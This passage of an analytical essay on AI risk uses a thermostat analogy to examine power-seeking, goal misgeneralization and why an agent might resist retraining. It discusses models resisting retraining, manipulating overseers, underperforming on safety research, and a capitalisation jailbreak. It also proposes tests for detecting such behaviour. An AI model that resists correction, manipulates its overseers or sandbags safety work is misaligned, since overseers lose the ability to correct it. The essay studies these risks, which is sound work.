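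Even an agent that reliably sought power in this sense might be harmless. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with most goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. As the theorems define power, an agent that puts itself in a better position to save the whales is also seeking power. Whether its success would be bad for people depends on its goals, but the argument was supposed to work without assumptions about those goals.

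### Targets that fit only the training conditions

A more promising approach starts from how training selects targets. *The Veto Variable* describes a theorem of this kind by Krakovna and Kramar (2023). They consider only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argue that an agent that learns one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This still requires a claim about most goals, though over a smaller range. The argument from goal misgeneralization needs only one bad case. A trained system may have a target that matches its designers' target only under training conditions, as the CoinRun agent did.

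The heated room shows how this could happen to a regulator. Suppose engineers reward a controller for keeping the room at 20 degrees, and it is 0 degrees outside on every day of training. A heater at a constant strength u eventually warms the room to 10u degrees above the outside temperature. A controller that learned to hold the room at 20 degrees would earn the full reward, and so would one that learned to hold the heater at strength 2. The second controller could even maintain its target despite disturbances, for example by drawing more current whenever the supply voltage dropped. When the outside temperature rises to 10 degrees in spring, the first controller keeps the room at 20, while the second heats it to 30.

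An engineer who wires in the setpoint avoids this problem, because the controller does not have to infer its target from examples. It subtracts the thermometer's reading from 20 in spring just as it did in winter. That rule may be the wrong one to build, but it does not change when conditions do. This protects only the parts that the engineer specified. A thermostat that sets its own schedule using a motion detector might learn that nobody is home on weekdays, and leave the house cold during the school holidays, when people are home.

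The engineer's setpoint also applies only to the sensor's reading, which may be a poor proxy for what people want. Machine learning has the same problem. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and put a bucket over its head. That reward was wrong, and designers could find this out by watching the agent in training. A misgeneralised target is harder to catch, because the reward can be correct and the agent can earn all of it. No measurement the engineers took during the winter would have distinguished the two heating controllers.

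Thorstad accepts that misgeneralization happens but doubts that it could become severe enough for catastrophe. An AI that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned in a sense, but this is no cause for concern. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweighed everything people care about. The known examples of misgeneralization are far less severe, and many involve very simple systems. Thorstad argues that as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations, there is less room for their goals to go wrong. GPT-4o, when asked to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, declined to consider giving everyone tumours for research and explained why that would be wrong.

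Wider training helps, as the experiments with moved coins showed. The conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because it tests what a model says about an action rather than what it does. In the replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often went ahead with attacks that it described as harmful when researchers asked it directly. A system may therefore have moral knowledge that doesn't control its choice of means. The attacks undermine Thorstad's reassurance, but they don't support the opposite conclusion, because they fell far short of disempowering humanity.

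Scott Alexander's essay *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* gives a reason to expect gaps in a model's moral behaviour even after very broad training. Developers punish and reward particular behaviour, and a model may learn a narrower lesson than they intended. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would answer if the question was written in alternating capital and small letters. Alexander imagines a system's moral behaviour as a landscape, with peaks at the situations covered in training and troughs furthest from them. Tasks that last a year could be in a trough, since nobody has time to train a model on many examples of them. Developers could look for the troughs and fill them in with further training, but this works only if the system does not resist.

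### Why a thermostat leaves its dial alone

A thermostat does not resist when someone turns its dial from 20 to 17. Its setpoint is an input, like the thermometer reading, and it can affect only the furnace. It cannot predict that someone will turn the dial, or prevent it. Many writers on AI risk expect advanced agents to resist changes to their goals. Tarsney gives the usual reason. If a powerful agent that wants as many paperclips as possible came to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so by default the agent will try to protect its goal.

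The room planner, which picks the heating schedule with the smallest sum of squared errors, can show what would have to change. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, the setpoint is 20, and the householder will turn the dial to 17 in an hour. Engineers add the dial to the planner's model, so that it correctly predicts that it will hold the room at 17 after the change. They also give it a way to lock the dial.

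Whether the planner locks the dial depends on which setpoint it uses to score the future. If it judges the whole day by its present setpoint of 20 degrees, every hour at 17 degrees adds an error of 3² = 9, which it can avoid by locking the dial. If it judges each hour by the setpoint in force at the time, the error is zero whenever the temperature matches the dial, whether at 17 or 20 degrees, so it has no reason to interfere. A system therefore resists a change of target only if its model includes its own future target, it judges plans by its present target, and it can affect the change, none of which is true of an ordinary thermostat.

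Scoring by the setpoint in force creates a different problem, however. When it is −10 outside, the heater can hold the room at only 15 degrees, so with the dial at 20 each hour adds an error of 25. A planner that could turn the dial would turn it down to 15 and have no error. The dial is safe from both kinds of planner only if they cannot affect it or if their plans leave out any effect they have on it. Engineers get this without extra work in a thermostat, but it is harder to arrange for a system that can write code and talk to the people who will retrain it.

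Some philosophers dispute the claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent which abandons a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it has at the time. It can do everything the old goal requires until the change, after which the goal is no longer its own. This argument concerns what rationality requires, and gives less reassurance about what a given machine will do. When the planner compares its options, its setpoint is still 20, and locking the dial is a means to 20 degrees this afternoon. If it selects the plan with the smallest predicted error from that setpoint, it will lock the dial, even if rationality does not require it to.

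Gallow rejects most of the supposedly convergent goals but finds a bias towards preserving desires, though it has exceptions. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left one again. To get what she wants, she has to let her desires change.

A more important exception is an agent that is unsure what its target should be. *The Veto Variable* applies only to agents that treat their objective as settled, and it accepts that the incentive can reverse for an agent with genuine doubts if its overseers are rational enough and its uncertainty is well calibrated. If the room planner treated the dial as evidence about what the householder would find comfortable, a turn to 17 would be useful information. Locking the dial would work against the planner's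 goal by making it more likely to keep the room at the wrong temperature. Its target, the householder's comfort, is just as stable as the other planner's 20 degrees, but it does not treat any particular temperature as final.

An agent that cares about human welfare still needs this kind of doubt. According to *The Veto Variable*, an agent certain that it knew how to promote welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, since that would defeat its goal, but it could still have a reason to manipulate the few people able to override it. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, any harm to those few is very small compared with the good it expects to do for everyone else.

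### Whether final goals stay fixed

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to an assumption that all these arguments seem to share, that an advanced AI would have a fixed final goal. *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022) describes the usual picture of such an AI as a wrapper. The system freely adopts and drops subgoals and learns whatever skills it needs, but an outermost loop directs it towards a single final goal that never changes. People are the best example anyone has of general intelligence, and they do not appear to work like this. They reconsider what they want out of life, and someone's deepest aims at 50 may be ones they would not have understood at 20.

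The objection is strongest against the paperclip maximiser, which must keep the same goal for centuries. It is weaker against Alexander's version of the argument, because Alexander already accepts it. He expects a trained AI to have a jumble of drives, reflexes and subgoals loosely related to what its developers rewarded, much as people have hunger, ambition and an interest in coin collecting rather than a single drive to reproduce. But such a system might still resist retraining, because an AI with many goals can have reasons to oppose a change, just as one with a single goal can. The start-up founder in Byrnes's example has many ordinary human motives, and he avoids LSD in case it changes them.

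Resistance also does not require a goal to stay fixed for long. The planner locks its dial at noon because the plan that includes locking it ranks higher than the alternatives under its setpoint at that time. If the setpoint drifted by itself at midnight, the dial would still have been locked all afternoon. Similarly, an AI whose goals changed over the years could deceive its developers this week about something it currently cares about.

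A further reply is that a capable agent would notice its own tendency to drift and stop it, so that even an AI that began with changeable goals would end up as a wrapper. This claim is too strong, because people often choose parenthood or a new career even when they foresee that it will change what they care about. Their present values include some trust in their future selves, or some curiosity about them. An AI that plans could have the same attitude, though training isn't guaranteed to produce it. Alexander treats the matter as an empirical question, and thinks that an experiment in which a Claude model resisted retraining had already ruled out the most optimistic answer by the end of 2024.

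### How to tell whether a model is protecting a target

Resistance to retraining can be hard to recognise. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but expects its trainers to reward another. It writes in its reasoning that giving the rewarded answer will keep training from changing its values, and then gives that answer.

The written reasoning would contain everything the planner needed to lock its dial: a prediction about its future values, a judgement by its present ones, and an action that would make a difference. But this would not show that the reasoning caused the answer. The expected answer is also the one likely to earn a reward, so a model with no interest in its future values could give it too. Researchers could test this by telling the model in some cases that its answer cannot affect its training. If the model was protecting its values, it should then give the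 answer it believes.

A model that passed this test might still be trying to preserve what it believes its developers want rather than a target of its own, like the planner that reads its dial as evidence of what the householder wants. If it had misunderstood its developers, it would be protecting the wrong target.

A preference could also appear as a difference in effort, as it did in the rats that pressed less for spoiled food. Researchers could give a model pairs of tasks that require the same skills and describe one task in each pair as safety research. If the model consistently did worse on the safety tasks without being told to, its effort would depend partly on what the work was for, and in that limited sense it would have a preference of its own.

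The gap would not show which preference caused it. A model trying to protect its targets would have a motive to hold back on safety research, since that research helps developers detect and change those targets. But a model might also hold back because a particular task seemed wrong to it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how much the model holds back on safety work that seems unethical but doesn't threaten its targets with how much it holds back on harmless-looking work that would make them easier to change.
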